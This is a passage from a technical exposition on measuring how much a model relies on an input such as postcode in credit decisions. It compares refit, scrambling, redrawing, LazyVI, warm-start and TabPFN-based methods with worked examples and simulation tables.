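If the full model never learned the pattern, postcode's refit importance is zero, however useful postcode is to the oracle. A badly fitted reduced model can make the estimate twice the true value. If both models perform 0.01 worse than their oracles, the errors cancel and the estimate is exactly right.

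Zhao and Williamson prove that an interval for refit importance also works as an interval for intrinsic importance if both models meet the n^(-1/4) condition and the true importance is above zero.

### How the two compare with 1,000 records

In a simulation, the oracles are known, so Zhao and Williamson could check how well the two kinds of importance agree. They compared the standard intrinsic method with MPLOCO. *Model-Agnostic Confidence Intervals for Feature Importance* (Gan, Zheng and Allen, 2022) introduced MPLOCO to measure importance in a trained model without refitting it or holding out data.

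MPLOCO trains many models, each on a *minipatch* (a random subset of both the records and the inputs), and uses their average as the predictor. To score the predictor on one record, the analyst averages the models that did not train on that record. The reduced prediction averages the subset of those models that also did not use the input of interest. The estimate is the mean difference in loss between the two predictions over all n records, and its standard error is the standard deviation of those differences divided by √n.

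Zhao and Williamson trained 500 models, each on a minipatch with 80% of the records and 80% of the inputs. About 100 of the models had therefore not trained on a given person's record, and about 20 of those had not used a given input either.

They generated 200 datasets, each with 1,000 records and 60 independent, normally distributed inputs. The outcome was yes or no, with log-odds of 2X1 − 2X2, so the other 58 inputs were irrelevant. (The paper prints an exponential function where it needs the logistic one, since a probability can't exceed 1.) The intrinsic importance of X1 was 0.0710.

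In the table, "learner's own value" is the refit importance of X1 for that type of learner. Zhao and Williamson approximated this value with large simulated test samples. Coverage is the share of 95% intervals that contained 0.0710.

| Method | Learner | Learner's own value | Mean estimate | Coverage of 0.0710 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPLOCO | Logistic regression | 0.0708 | 0.0692 | 92.0% |
| MPLOCO | Linear regression | 0.0571 | 0.0588 | 58.5% |
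| MPLOCO | Strong random forest | 0.0690 | 0.0540 | 8.0% |
| MPLOCO | Medium random forest | 0.0672 | 0.0496 | 0.5% |
| MPLOCO | Weak random forest | 0.0612 | 0.0363 | 0% |
| Intrinsic | Logistic regression | 0.0708 | 0.0720 | 88.0% |
| Intrinsic | Linear regression | 0.0571 | 0.0619 | 90.0% |
| Intrinsic | Random forest | 0.0690 | 0.0592 | 57.5% |

Logistic regression has the right form for this population, so its own value almost equals the intrinsic importance. Linear regression's value falls short of the intrinsic importance by 0.0139. By the identity, this shortfall is the full linear model's squared distance from its oracle minus the reduced linear model's squared distance from its own. The full oracle is a steep S-shaped curve, which a straight line fits poorly. Removing X1 flattens the curve, so a straight line fits it better.

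The random forest's result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to certify intrinsic importance, because only 57.5% of its intervals contained the true value. Its estimates were too low by 0.0118 on average, or 1.7 times the average standard error. A bias that large would by itself reduce coverage to about 60%. Linear regression did better only because its intervals were about three and a half times as wide. Even with the correct logistic model, coverage was 88%, so 1,000 records were too few for the large-sample theory to hold well.

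With linear regression, MPLOCO's intervals contained the learner's own value 86.5% of the time and the intrinsic importance 58.5% of the time. With random forests, they contained the learner's own value at most 11% of the time. This low rate doesn't prove that the method's guarantee failed, because Zhao and Williamson compared all 200 intervals with one fixed value for each learner, whereas the guarantee concerns the particular ensemble trained in each run.

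Another of their simulations had 800 inputs in 14 overlapping groups. In all 500 runs, both methods found the three groups that mattered. But MPLOCO gave each of those groups an importance of 0.080, while the intrinsic method gave each about 0.053. The three groups shared inputs, so any minipatch that lacked one whole group also lacked the other two. So MPLOCO was measuring the loss of all three groups at once, which explains why it gave them identical scores.

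### Why refitting describes a training procedure

Refit importance compares two models, one of which is the lender's own. Cheng and Zheng (2026) write in *LOCO-AdaMP* that the size of a LOCO score reflects how much the trained model relies on the input. Fisher and colleagues disagree, because the score depends on both models.

Cheng and Zheng's own method supports the objection. It improves on MPLOCO by training in several rounds, each drawing inputs roughly in proportion to their importance in the previous round. This helps when only a few inputs matter, since most uniformly drawn minipatches would then contain none of them. To score an input, an analyst could keep the final drawing probabilities and average only the models that lack the input, or run all the rounds again without it. Cheng and Zheng prefer to keep the probabilities because the comparison is then more local. Both choices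 are reasonable, but they can give different scores for the same full model, so the score can't be a property of that model alone.

Refit importance can be zero even for a model that penalises applicants for their postcode, if the retrained model gets the same information from local house prices.

LOCO and MPLOCO intervals also describe different models from the one a lender would ordinarily deploy. Lenders usually want to train their final model on all their records, but a LOCO interval describes models trained on only part of them. MPLOCO uses all the records but describes an ensemble of minipatch models.

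### How much data it takes to judge a procedure

A lender might accept that refit importance describes its training procedure and want a certificate for that procedure. Certifying a procedure requires far more data than certifying one model.

*The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* (Luo and Barber, 2024) distinguishes the expected loss of one fitted model from the expected loss of an algorithm, which also averages over the training sets the algorithm might receive. The loss of a fitted model is easy to estimate from held-out records. If the model gets 90% of 1,000 such records right, the 95% margin of error is about two percentage points, regardless of how the lender trained it.

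For algorithms, Luo and Barber study *black-box tests*, in which the analyst can run the training code as often as they like, on real or synthetic data, but can't read the code. Let n be the number of records in one training run and N the number available. Suppose that two outcomes are equally common, that perfect prediction is possible, and that the analyst wants to show that an algorithm does better than guessing. If the test limits false alarms to α for every algorithm and population, the chance that it succeeds for an algorithm with error rate R is at most about

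α(2 − 2R)^(N/n)

If the analyst has just one more record than a training run uses, a 5% test detects even a perfect algorithm only about 10% of the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the analyst needs at least four times as many records as one training run uses if the algorithm is perfect, and nearly seven times as many if it is wrong a quarter of the time. When the loss has no upper limit, the chance of detection never exceeds the test's significance level, α, no matter how many records there are.

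The analyst can learn from the available records only how the algorithm behaves on data like them. The algorithm might train well on every dataset the analyst can build from these records and still fail whenever the training data include a kind of record missing from them. Clever reuse of the data doesn't help much. Luo and Barber show that a very simple test nearly reaches the limit in some settings. It divides the records into batches of n + 1, trains on n records from each batch, tests on the remaining one, and counts the errors.

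The limit also applies to *stable* algorithms, whose predictions change little when one training record is removed, unless the stability is extreme. In that case, all training runs produce models with nearly the same expected loss, so testing one model is enough.

Luo and Barber prove similar limits for comparing two algorithms, such as training with and without postcode. From one dataset, the lender can certify that a particular reduced model does worse than a particular full model, but not, without further assumptions, that its training procedure would usually do worse without postcode. The theory of intrinsic importance avoids this limit by assuming that the trained models come close to their oracles, in which case different training runs give similar models.

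### The range of reliance among good models

Fisher and colleagues avoid retraining by scrambling the input and running the same model again. To estimate the average loss after scrambling, they combine each person's value of the input with the outcome and remaining inputs of every other person. If the model was fixed in advance, this average is normally distributed in large samples, so the lender can compute an ordinary confidence interval for its model's reliance on the input.

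Their main interest is in how much the answer depends on the choice of model. Often many models predict about equally well while relying on different inputs. They define *model class reliance* as the range

[min MR(f), max MR(f)]

where MR(f) is the loss of model f after scrambling divided by its loss before. The minimum and maximum run over every model in a chosen class whose expected loss is at most ε above that of a reference model. They call these models a *Rashomon set*, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event.

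If the top of the range is low, no good model in the class relies much on postcode, and the lender can drop it with little loss of accuracy. If the bottom is high, every good model in the class relies on postcode. If the range is wide, the lender may be able to replace its model with one that relies less on postcode and predicts nearly as well.

Fisher and colleagues derived finite-sample bounds on the range, but these were too wide to be useful, so they used a bootstrap in their analysis of COMPAS. They could calculate the range for linear and kernel regression but left neural networks as an open problem.

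*Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) solves the computational problem for small decision trees with an algorithm that lists every nearly optimal tree. An analyst can then calculate each tree's reliance on an input and take the minimum and maximum. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) records each good model's reliance on all the inputs together, which can show, for example, that models that rely less on postcode rely more on income. *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023) studies how importance is distributed over all the good models, because a range gives only the possible values.

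A lender that can run its own model doesn't need a range to find out how much that model relies on postcode. The range is useful for an outsider who can't run the model, as with COMPAS, or for someone choosing between models.

### Two models that agree on every real applicant

Scrambling has a weakness when inputs are related. Suppose X1 and X2 are always equal and have variance 1, and Y = X1 + noise, where the noise also has variance 1. Model A outputs X1 as its prediction of Y and ignores X2, while Model B outputs X2 and ignores X1.

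| Measure for X1 | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic importance | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in squared error after redrawing X1 given X2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling X1 | 2 | 0 |

The intrinsic importance of X1 is zero because X2 carries the same information. Redrawing X1 from its distribution given X2 always returns the original value, so neither model's output changes. The same holds for X2. An auditor who relied on these two measures would conclude that neither model uses either input, although each depends entirely on one of them. Testing X1 and X2 as a group would reveal the dependence but wouldn't show which input each model uses.

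Shuffling X1 does distinguish the models. If X1′ is the value from another person, A's error becomes X1 + noise − X1′, which has variance 3, while B's error still has variance 1. But in practically every shuffled record, X1 differs from X2, which never happens in the population. The increase of 2 in A's error variance therefore describes how A behaves on combinations of inputs that no applicant has.

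That behaviour may still matter. If X1 and X2 come from two databases and one develops a fault, A and B will react differently. In other cases the result is misleading. Ewald and colleagues consider a model that predicts X1 − X2, where X1 again always equals X2 and the outcome is unrelated to either. The model's output is zero for everyone, but shuffling X1 raises the squared error by 2, so an input with no effect on any real prediction appears important.

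Duplicates also undermine model class reliance. The model aX1 + (1 − a)X2 makes the same predictions as A and B on real applicants for any value of a, but its ratio after shuffling X1 is 1 + 2a², which is 201 for the model 10X1 − 9X2. The range therefore starts at 1 and has no upper bound unless the class limits the size of the coefficients.

A and B give the same output on every input that occurs, so no test that uses only such inputs can tell them apart, however much data it has. To find out which input a model uses, someone has to try unrealistic inputs or examine the model's internal computation.

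### Treating the model's output as the outcome

For many audits, how the model treats real applicants is exactly what matters. The lender can then use the theory of intrinsic importance in another way, by making the frozen model's own score the outcome to predict. The full oracle for this outcome is the model f itself, which makes no errors. The unscaled intrinsic importance of s becomes

E[Var(f(X) | X-s)] = ½ E[(f(Xs, X-s) − f(X̃s, X-s))²]

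Here X̃s is a new value for the inputs in s, drawn at random from applicants who have the same values of all the other inputs. The two sides are equal because the variance of a distribution is half the average squared difference between two independent draws from it.

Scientists who study computer simulations divide this quantity by the variance of the output and call the result the *total-effect index*, or total-order sensitivity index. Aufiero and Janson (2022) construct confidence intervals for it in *Surrogate-based global sensitivity analysis with statistical guarantees via floodgate*. They apply their method to hydrological and meteorological models, but it also applies to any other deterministic function of its inputs, including a credit model.

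The simplest estimate has four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of applicants.
2. For each one, draw a new postcode from its distribution given the applicant's other inputs.
3. Run the frozen model on the original and on the altered application.
4. Average half the squared differences between the two scores, and use their standard deviation to calculate a confidence interval.

The lender doesn't retrain anything, so its result doesn't depend on how fast a learner approaches its oracle. It also doesn't need to know who repaid, so it can include the applicants it turned away. It can get a tight upper bound too, because the obstacle to upper bounds on intrinsic importance was noise in the outcome, and a fixed model's score has none.

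The table compares four frozen models on the earlier example, in which three equally common postcodes have default rates of 4%, 7% and 10%. The intrinsic importance of postcode in this example is 0.0006.

| Predictions for the three postcodes | Half the average squared change in output | Rise in squared-error loss after redrawing |
|---|---|---|
| 4%, 7%, 10% | 0.0006 | 0.0012 |
| 5%, 5%, 8% | 0.0002 | 0.0006 |
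| 7%, 7%, 7% | 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 7%, 4% | 0.0006 | −0.0012 |

The last model reverses the pattern, so scrambling the postcodes improves its predictions, even though its output depends on postcode as much as the oracle's does. In general, expanding the squares shows that the loss rises by twice the average covariance between f and f0 given the other inputs, which can be zero or negative even when the output changes a great deal. A rejected applicant would want to know about the change in output, whereas a lender deciding whether to keep postcode in the model would look at the loss. Fisher and colleagues note that Datta and colleagues had already measured changes in output without using a loss, in 2016.

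For the model that predicts 5%, 5% and 8%, a sample of 10,000 applicants would typically give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 0.000204, just above the true value of 0.0002.

Running the model can become expensive, because each input needs its own altered copy of every application. With 10,000 applicants and 250 inputs, the lender would run the model about 2.5 million times. Aufiero and Janson reduce this number by using a *surrogate* g, a cheap model that imitates f. They prove that, for any surrogate,

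E[(f − m)²] − E[(f − g)²] ≤ E[Var(f | X-s)] ≤ E[(f − m)²]

where m is the average of g over the values of s, given the other inputs. The upper limit holds because m doesn't use s, so it can't predict f better than the best predictor without s. The distance between the limits is the surrogate's own squared error. If that error is 1% of the variance of f, the total-effect index is known to within 0.01, apart from sampling error. A poor surrogate makes the interval wide but not wrong, and the expensive model has to run only once for each applicant in the sample.

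### When nothing changes

If none of the 10,000 outputs change, the standard deviation of the differences is zero and the ordinary confidence interval shrinks to a single point. That interval is too narrow, because another sample might have contained a change. The lender can use an exact binomial bound instead. If p is the probability that redrawing a random applicant's postcode changes the decision, the chance of seeing no change in 10,000 independent trials is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.0003. The lender can therefore state with 95% confidence that redrawing the postcode would change fewer than about 0.03% of decisions.

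This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound from 1934, which *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) also uses for language models that act as safety filters. It holds at any sample size and requires no assumptions about how the model works, but the trials must be independent, so ten redraws for each of 1,000 applicants don't count as 10,000 trials. The bound suits decisions better than scores, since a score may change in its last decimal place with every redraw.

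A "case" here is one applicant with one redrawn postcode. If only one of a thousand equally likely postcodes would turn an applicant's approval into a refusal, that applicant counts as only one thousandth of an applicant in p. So the share of applicants for whom some postcode would change the decision could be far above 0.03%.

The bound also depends on drawing postcodes from the right distribution. If there were only four inputs with a few categories each, the lender would have many applicants who match on everything but postcode. With exact incomes and long repayment histories, hardly anyone matches, so the lender has to model the distribution. If that model nearly always returns the original postcode, the credit model will appear not to rely on postcode. If it ignores the link between postcode and income, it will produce unrealistic applicants, as shuffling does.

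The result also doesn't carry over to other populations. *Themis*, a tool described in *Fairness Testing* (2017), estimates how often a program's output changes when an attribute changes, and keeps sampling until it reaches a chosen margin of error. But it draws its test cases uniformly from all the input combinations the program accepts. A program might treat most of these combinations fairly and still discriminate among the few that are common in practice. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) similarly warns that its certificates for language models that grade text apply only to the tested set of comparisons and the chosen way of altering them, with no guarantee for new contexts.

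Rare triggers are the hardest to exclude. If postcode changes the decision in one case in 100,000, a test with 10,000 redraws has about a 10% chance of finding an example. Certifying that the share is below one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 redraws with no change in the decision. Even that result wouldn't protect the lender from someone who knew the trigger and used it deliberately, because p is an average over ordinary applicants.

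In text, it isn't even clear what it means to change one input. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives high-confidence bounds on how often a language model's responses are unbiased, over a distribution of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention. But swapping the group also changes the wording, and language models react to wording. In *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026), changing the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing one sentence instead changed its answer 14.1% of the time, a statistically indistinguishable rate.

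Yang and colleagues therefore recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes about as many words. When they reanalysed a medical benchmark that had seemed to show sensitivity to gender and writing style, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same approach found a clear gender bias when models had to guess people's occupations from short biographies. An auditor who wants to certify that a model responds to gender needs this comparison, because rewording alone changes some answers. An upper bound on the share of changed answers is still valid without the comparison, but it includes the changes caused by rewording, so it may be much too high.

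## Reducing the cost of refitting for large networks

An auditor can measure how much a frozen model relies on an input by running the model on altered records. Estimating intrinsic importance takes more computation because it also requires a good approximation of the best predictor that doesn't use that input. The standard procedure trains a new model for this.

### Counting the trainings

With K folds and p inputs, the procedure trains one full model and p reduced models in each fold, for a total of K(p + 1). With five folds and 250 inputs, that is 1,255 trainings, which would take 24 years on the same hardware if each took a week. Using a single held-out set instead of cross-fitting reduces this to p + 1 trainings, or 251, but widens the interval. If the network already exists and its developers kept some records out of training, it can serve as the full model, but each reduced model still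 takes as much computation to train as the original network did.

The lender may be able to avoid refitting its large network by estimating intrinsic importance with boosted trees, or any other learner that trains quickly and comes close to both oracles. It shouldn't compare its large network with a reduced model from a simpler learner, because the reduced model's weaker fit would make every input look important. Refitting becomes an obstacle when only a large network predicts well. MPLOCO avoids separate refits but requires training hundreds of models at the start.

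### Blanking the input

The substitute for retraining that requires the least computation is to replace the input with its average and run the trained network unchanged. Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022) call this "dropout" in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, although it isn't the training technique of the same name.

In the earlier example where Y = X1 + X2 + noise, when X1 and X2 have a correlation of 0.9, blanking X1 raises the loss by 1, but the intrinsic importance of X1 is 0.19. Retraining without X1 would raise the weight on X2 from 1 to 1.9, because X2 partly predicts X1, whereas blanking leaves that weight at 1. For linear models, Gao and colleagues prove that blanking overstates the importance by the input's squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other inputs can predict, which is 0.81 here.

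Blanking can overstate importance even when the inputs are unrelated. If Y = X1² + noise and X1 has a standard normal distribution, the blanked model predicts 0 for everyone, although the best constant prediction is 1. Blanking X1 therefore raises the loss by 3, while its intrinsic importance is only 2.

For the oracle, any error from blanking an input overstates that input's importance. The blanked oracle is one of the rules that ignore the input, so it can't do better than the best of them. For a trained network, blanking can also understate importance, because blanking an input that the network never learned to use doesn't change its predictions.

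### LazyVI

Gao and colleagues start from the blanked network and estimate how retraining would change its weights. Their method, LazyVI, has five steps.

1. Train the full network on part of the records.
2. Replace the input with its average in those records, and record the blanked network's error on each one.
3. For each record, calculate the gradient of the network's output, which is how much the output would change with a small change in each weight.
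4. Find the change in the weights that best corrects the errors, treating the output as a linear function of the weights. A penalty on the squared size of the change keeps it small.
5. Add this change to the weights, and compare the losses of the full and the corrected network on held-out records.

Step 4 is a ridge regression, which a computer can solve directly. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, suppose the network is a linear model with a weight of 1 on each input. The table shows the results for different penalties, assuming enough records that sampling error is negligible.

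| Penalty | Corrected weight on X2 | Estimated importance of X1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.90 | 0.19 |
| 0.1 | 1.82 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.45 | 0.39 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With no penalty, LazyVI matches retraining exactly, and with a very large one it does no better than blanking. The analyst chooses the penalty by cross-validation.

A real network isn't linear in its weights, so the correction is reliable only if the weights don't have to change much. The full network's weights are a good starting point. When Gao and colleagues linearised around random weights instead, the estimates were much less accurate and varied more.

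Their theorem says that the corrected network's distance from the reduced oracle shrinks in proportion to n^(-1/4), if the network is wide enough and the gradients can represent the correction. It also assumes that the sum of each record's gradient times its blanking error stays bounded as records accumulate. In the linear example, this sum grows in proportion to n whenever the inputs are correlated. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the simplest case in which blanking fails, even though LazyVI handles that case well.

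In a simulation with 1,000 records and four independent inputs, LazyVI took 0.6 seconds on average, including choosing the penalty, while retraining took 7.5 seconds. Both methods gave intervals with about the right coverage. Gao and colleagues also used output from a climate model to predict winter rainfall in the south-western United States from ten ocean temperature indices. Several of the indices for El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, were nearly collinear. Blanking greatly overstated the importance of two of them, while LazyVI came much closer to retraining. With 220 ocean locations as inputs, LazyVI's speed advantage was smaller, as it took 1.8 seconds and retraining took 3.2.

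These networks had hidden layers of only 50 to 100 units. Step 3 produces one number per record for every weight, which would be 10^14 numbers for 100,000 records and a billion weights. The analyst can instead use a matrix that compares every pair of records, but needs a new one for each input. For the 500,000 participants in the UK Biobank, each matrix would have 250 billion entries.

### The 2026 extension to yes-or-no outcomes

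The rate in Gao and colleagues' theorem is slightly too slow, because the distance has to shrink faster than n^(-1/4). *Variable Importance Identification Through Lazy Training for Binary Classification* tightens the analysis to show that the leftover error in the importance shrinks faster than n^(-1/2), as the inference theory requires. It also replaces the ridge regression with a penalised logistic regression, which suits binary outcomes such as default.

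The paper's simulations had 5,000 records and ten independent inputs, nine of which affected the outcome. The table shows the results for nonlinear effects. The third test is the one by Dai, Shen and Pan that adds random noise to the estimate.

| Test | Detection rates for the nine relevant inputs | False alarm rate | Total seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LazyVI | 96.0% to 100% | 4.7% | 33,766 |
| Logistic regression | 3.2% to 100% | 3.7% | Not given |
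| Dai, Shen and Pan | 2.4% to 84.6% | 2.0% | 166,551 |

When the effects were linear, LazyVI detected all nine inputs every time, had a false alarm rate of 5.9%, and took about a quarter as long as Dai, Shen and Pan's test.

The false alarm rates are close to the intended 5%, but the theorem doesn't explain why. A false alarm can occur only when an input's true importance is zero, and then the normal distribution in the theorem has a variance of zero. In that case the theorem shows that the estimate is small compared with n^(-1/2), but not that dividing it by its estimated standard error gives a valid test. LazyVI may do well here because the corrected network has most of the same errors as the full network, and these cancel. The one useless input in the simulations was independent of the others, and a correlated one would be a harder test.

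The theorem also requires the number of weights to grow more slowly than √n / log n. This expression is about 8 for 5,000 records and would reach 3,050, the approximate number of weights in the simulated network, only at roughly 4.6 billion records. The condition clearly doesn't describe large networks, which the paper lists as future work, although a condition about growth doesn't set an exact limit for any one sample. The theorem also requires a far stronger penalty than the simulations used. The penalty must exceed n^(-1/4), which is about 0.12 for 5,000 records, by a factor that grows with n, but the simulations used at most 0.0056.

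The paper also reports a test of how important parts of an image are to a network trained to tell handwritten eights from nines. Retraining estimated the importance of the bottom half at 0.075, LazyVI at 0.129 and blanking at 1.050. For a small patch where the lower loop of the eight closes, LazyVI was only 7% above retraining, while blanking was too high by a factor of four. These figures are only a rough guide, because the paper gives two conflicting sets of results for some other regions. The top half, for example, is highly significant in one set and not significant in the other.

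In this experiment, the final LazyVI fit took 4 to 5 seconds per region, and retraining took 11 to 25 seconds. But the LazyVI time leaves out the 30 fits needed to choose the penalty. If each took as long as the final one, the total would be about 140 seconds per region, and retraining would be several times faster.

### Continuing from the trained weights

Another option is to blank the input and continue training from the full network's weights. This *warm start* usually needs far fewer steps than training from random weights. In *Reliable and scalable variable importance estimation via warm-start and early stopping*, Sun and Raskutti (2024) set aside some of the training records for validation and stop training when the validation loss has not improved for several rounds. They then compare the full and retrained networks on a separate held-out set.

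Stopping early saves computation and prevents overfitting. If the analyst stops too early, though, the network hasn't finished adapting to the missing input, so its loss is too high and the input looks too important. Blanking the input also overstates its importance, but by more.

Sun and Raskutti prove that the squared distance to the reduced oracle shrinks at least as fast as N^(-1/2), where N is the number of records. For one kind of network, with inputs scaled to length 1 and no constant terms, they prove a faster rate of N^(-p/(p+1)), where p is the number of inputs. This is fast enough for valid confidence intervals when there are two or more inputs. The proofs use an ideal stopping time that depends on the unknown oracle, so the practical version uses validation records to decide when to stop.

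They tested networks with a hidden width of 2,048 on 5,000 records. Over 100 simulated datasets, the 95% intervals contained the true importance close to 95% of the time when it was above zero. When it was zero, coverage dropped sharply, as the theory predicts. LazyVI was about as accurate in their comparison but much slower, because choosing its penalty takes a long time with this many records. For Shapley values, warm starts were two to three times faster than retraining.

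The method also works for boosted trees, but the proof applies only to a version that adds a lot of random noise to the choice of splits. The experiments used less noise than the proof requires, and the coverage of the intervals fell when the inputs were highly correlated.

Warm starts seem easier to use on a very large network than LazyVI, because they need only ordinary training steps. Gao and colleagues tried a single step on a small convolutional network for handwritten digits and nearly matched retraining in a fifth of the time. The total computation still grows with the number of inputs. If each warm start took 1% as much computation as the original training, 250 inputs would take two and a half times as much as the original training.

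The guarantees are harder to extend because they assume a network so wide that it behaves almost like a linear model around its starting weights. In practice, large networks generally learn new internal features as they train, which this theory leaves out. A warm start may still work on such a network, but the analyst would have to check by fully retraining it without a few of the inputs.

### Redrawing the input instead of refitting

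The reduced oracle is an average of the full oracle's predictions, so an analyst can approximate it without training a second model to predict the outcome. In *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2026) base their estimator of intrinsic importance on a 2008 proposal by Strobl and colleagues to scramble an input while preserving its relationship with the others.

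1. Train the full model once.
2. Train a simple model, such as a lasso, to predict the input from the other inputs.
3. Make several copies of each held-out record. In each copy, replace the input with its predicted value plus the prediction error from another randomly chosen record.
4. Run the full model on the copies and average its predictions. This average is the reduced prediction.
5. Subtract the full model's loss from the loss of the reduced prediction. Under squared error with m copies, multiply the result by m/(m + 1).

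The last step corrects for the randomness in the draws. An average of m draws varies around the reduced oracle, and this variation adds 1/m of the true importance to the loss. If the true importance is 0.19, the uncorrected estimate is 0.38 with one draw and 0.209 with ten.

This replaces hundreds of trainings of a complex model with hundreds of simple regressions. Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that the estimator is efficient with many draws if the full model and the model of the input both meet the n^(-1/4) condition. Step 3 also requires the input to equal a function of the other inputs plus independent noise. Normally distributed inputs meet this requirement, but it makes no sense for a postcode, so new postcodes would have to be drawn in a different way.

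For a useless input, the estimate goes to zero if either the full model learns to ignore the input or the draws come from the right distribution. In a linear model with normal inputs, the estimator's bias for such an input shrinks in proportion to 1/n², compared with 1/n for refitting.

For useful inputs, a poor full model makes the estimate too low. Under squared error, with many draws from the correct distribution, the expected estimate is

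ψ − E[((f0 − f0,-s) − (f − f̄))²]

where f is the trained model and f̄ is its average over the redrawn values. The part subtracted is the squared difference between how the oracle and the model respond to the input. For the earlier model that predicts 5%, 5% and 8% for the three postcodes, the expected estimate is 0.0004, against an intrinsic importance of 0.0006.

If the distribution is wrong, the estimate can be too high. In the example with a correlation of 0.9, drawing X1 without regard to X2 and averaging the predictions gives the same result as blanking.

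The experiments used up to 100 inputs and combinations of standard learners such as random forests and boosted trees. In a nonlinear simulation with 50 correlated inputs, the estimates approached the true importance of a relevant input, while refitting gave more variable results for useless inputs. The method only has to run the full model, so a network's size does not in itself rule it out. But with 250 inputs, 10,000 records and 100 draws, the model would have to run 250 million times.

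### Models that need no retraining

Refitting takes little computation with TabPFN, a newer kind of network for tables of data. Its developers trained this transformer in advance on millions of artificial datasets. The user supplies labelled records together with the new cases, and the network predicts the outcomes in one pass without changing its weights. *TabPFN* (2025) explains this process to statisticians as approximate Bayesian inference.

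To drop postcode, the lender deletes that column from the labelled records and the new cases, then runs the network again. Rundel, Kobialka and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for TabPFN* that this makes LOCO practical for a transformer. The analysis that needed 1,255 trainings now needs the same number of passes through the network. Although the weights stay the same, this still compares two predictors, because the network learns from different records each time.

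A single pass can require a lot of computation. *On the Uncertainty Quantification Ability of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) gives the amount as proportional to N(N + M), where N is the number of labelled records and M the number of new cases. Doubling both quadruples it. In 2024, Rundel and colleagues reported a recommended limit of 1,024 labelled records, but by 2025 the developers were claiming the best results on datasets of up to 10,000. Shapley values multiply the computation because they require a pass for each subset of inputs. In *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), one version of TabPFN took from about half a minute to more than 11 hours, depending on the experiment.

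Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, tested whether such networks recover the true importance of inputs in simulated populations. For intrinsic importance, two of the networks were better on average than boosted trees at ranking the inputs and estimating their relative sizes. The networks and the trees were more often about equal at identifying which inputs mattered. Part of the networks' advantage may come from the study's design, because the boosted trees, when refitted without an input, had to reuse settings chosen for the full set.

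The study scored the estimates on ranking, selection and relative size, so it doesn't establish that confidence intervals would be valid. Valid intervals would require the network to converge to both oracles faster than n^(-1/4). The network's weights were fixed before it was given any of the lender's records, so whether it keeps converging as records accumulate depends on what it learned from artificial data.

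*Valid Feature-Level Inference for Tabular Foundation Models via the Conditional Randomization Test* (Salem, 2026) avoids this condition by testing only whether an input matters. One TabPFN model predicts the outcome, and another predicts the input from the other inputs. The test redraws the input 1,000 times from the second model's predictions and checks whether the first model does better with the real values than with nearly all of the redrawn ones. A poor model of the outcome can cause the test to miss an important input but doesn't cause false alarms, provided the redrawn values come from the right distribution.

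The test found every relevant input in eight of 11 simulated datasets. The highest false alarm rate was 10%, on a dataset with two closely related inputs, and Salem suggests that an inaccurate model of the input may be responsible. But that rate comes from only two false alarms in 20 tests (five repetitions with four useless inputs each). If the tests were independent, a valid test at the 5% level would produce at least two false alarms about a quarter of the time.

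## Applying the method to language and image models

A lender can remove postcode from a table by deleting a column, but there is no column to delete in a letter explaining why an applicant wants the loan. The address may be at the top, in the middle or missing, and a remark about the local school may reveal where the applicant lives. Before measuring an input's importance to a language or image model, an analyst has to define the input, what removing it means, and which texts or images the result covers.

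### Inputs without columns

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. The token at a given position makes a poor input, because the 57th token of one letter is unrelated to the 57th token of another. Pixels have the same problem unless the pictures are aligned, as scans of handwritten digits usually are. Better inputs are those that have the same role in every case, such as the whole letter, the question in an exam prompt, or one region of an aligned scan.

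A single token or pixel also shares most of its information with its neighbours. Suppose the outcome is an object's brightness, and 100 pixels each show that brightness plus independent noise. The brightness and each pixel's noise have variance 1. The best prediction from m pixels then has a mean squared error of 1/(m + 1). Removing one of the 100 pixels raises the error from 1/101 to 1/100, so its importance is about 0.0001. Removing all 100 raises the error to 1, so the importance of the group is about 0.99.

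Analysts can remove words by deleting them, blanking them out or replacing them with other plausible words. Each method gives a valid intrinsic importance if they train the reduced model on the altered texts, but each leaves different information behind. Suppose the lender blanks out every mention of an occupation. The blanks still show who mentioned an occupation and how many words they used. The reduced oracle can use that information, so the estimate is lower than the importance of everything the letter conveys about occupation.

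### Earlier uses of the same idea

Hooker and colleagues encountered the redundancy of images in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They tested rankings of pixels with a procedure called remove-and-retrain (ROAR), which replaces the top-ranked pixels in every image with the average colour, retrains the network and measures the fall in accuracy. Many popular rankings did no better than a random one. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the retrained network still classified about 64% of the images correctly, compared with about 77% for the original network.

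ROAR blanks different pixels in each image, so the shape of the blanked area can reveal the image's class. If a ranking picks out the outline of a bird, for example, blanking those pixels leaves a bird-shaped hole. Rong and colleagues (2022) showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* that this leak strongly affects ROAR's results. They filled the gaps with values predicted from neighbouring pixels, which makes the hole harder to detect, and did not retrain the model.

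Dai, Shen and Pan, whose test adds random noise to the estimate, applied it to images of handwritten sevens and nines. They avoided the leak by covering the same region in every image, so the region's shape carries no information about the digit. Under the test's assumptions about how well the networks fit, a rejection certifies that the region helps to distinguish sevens from nines in that population of images.

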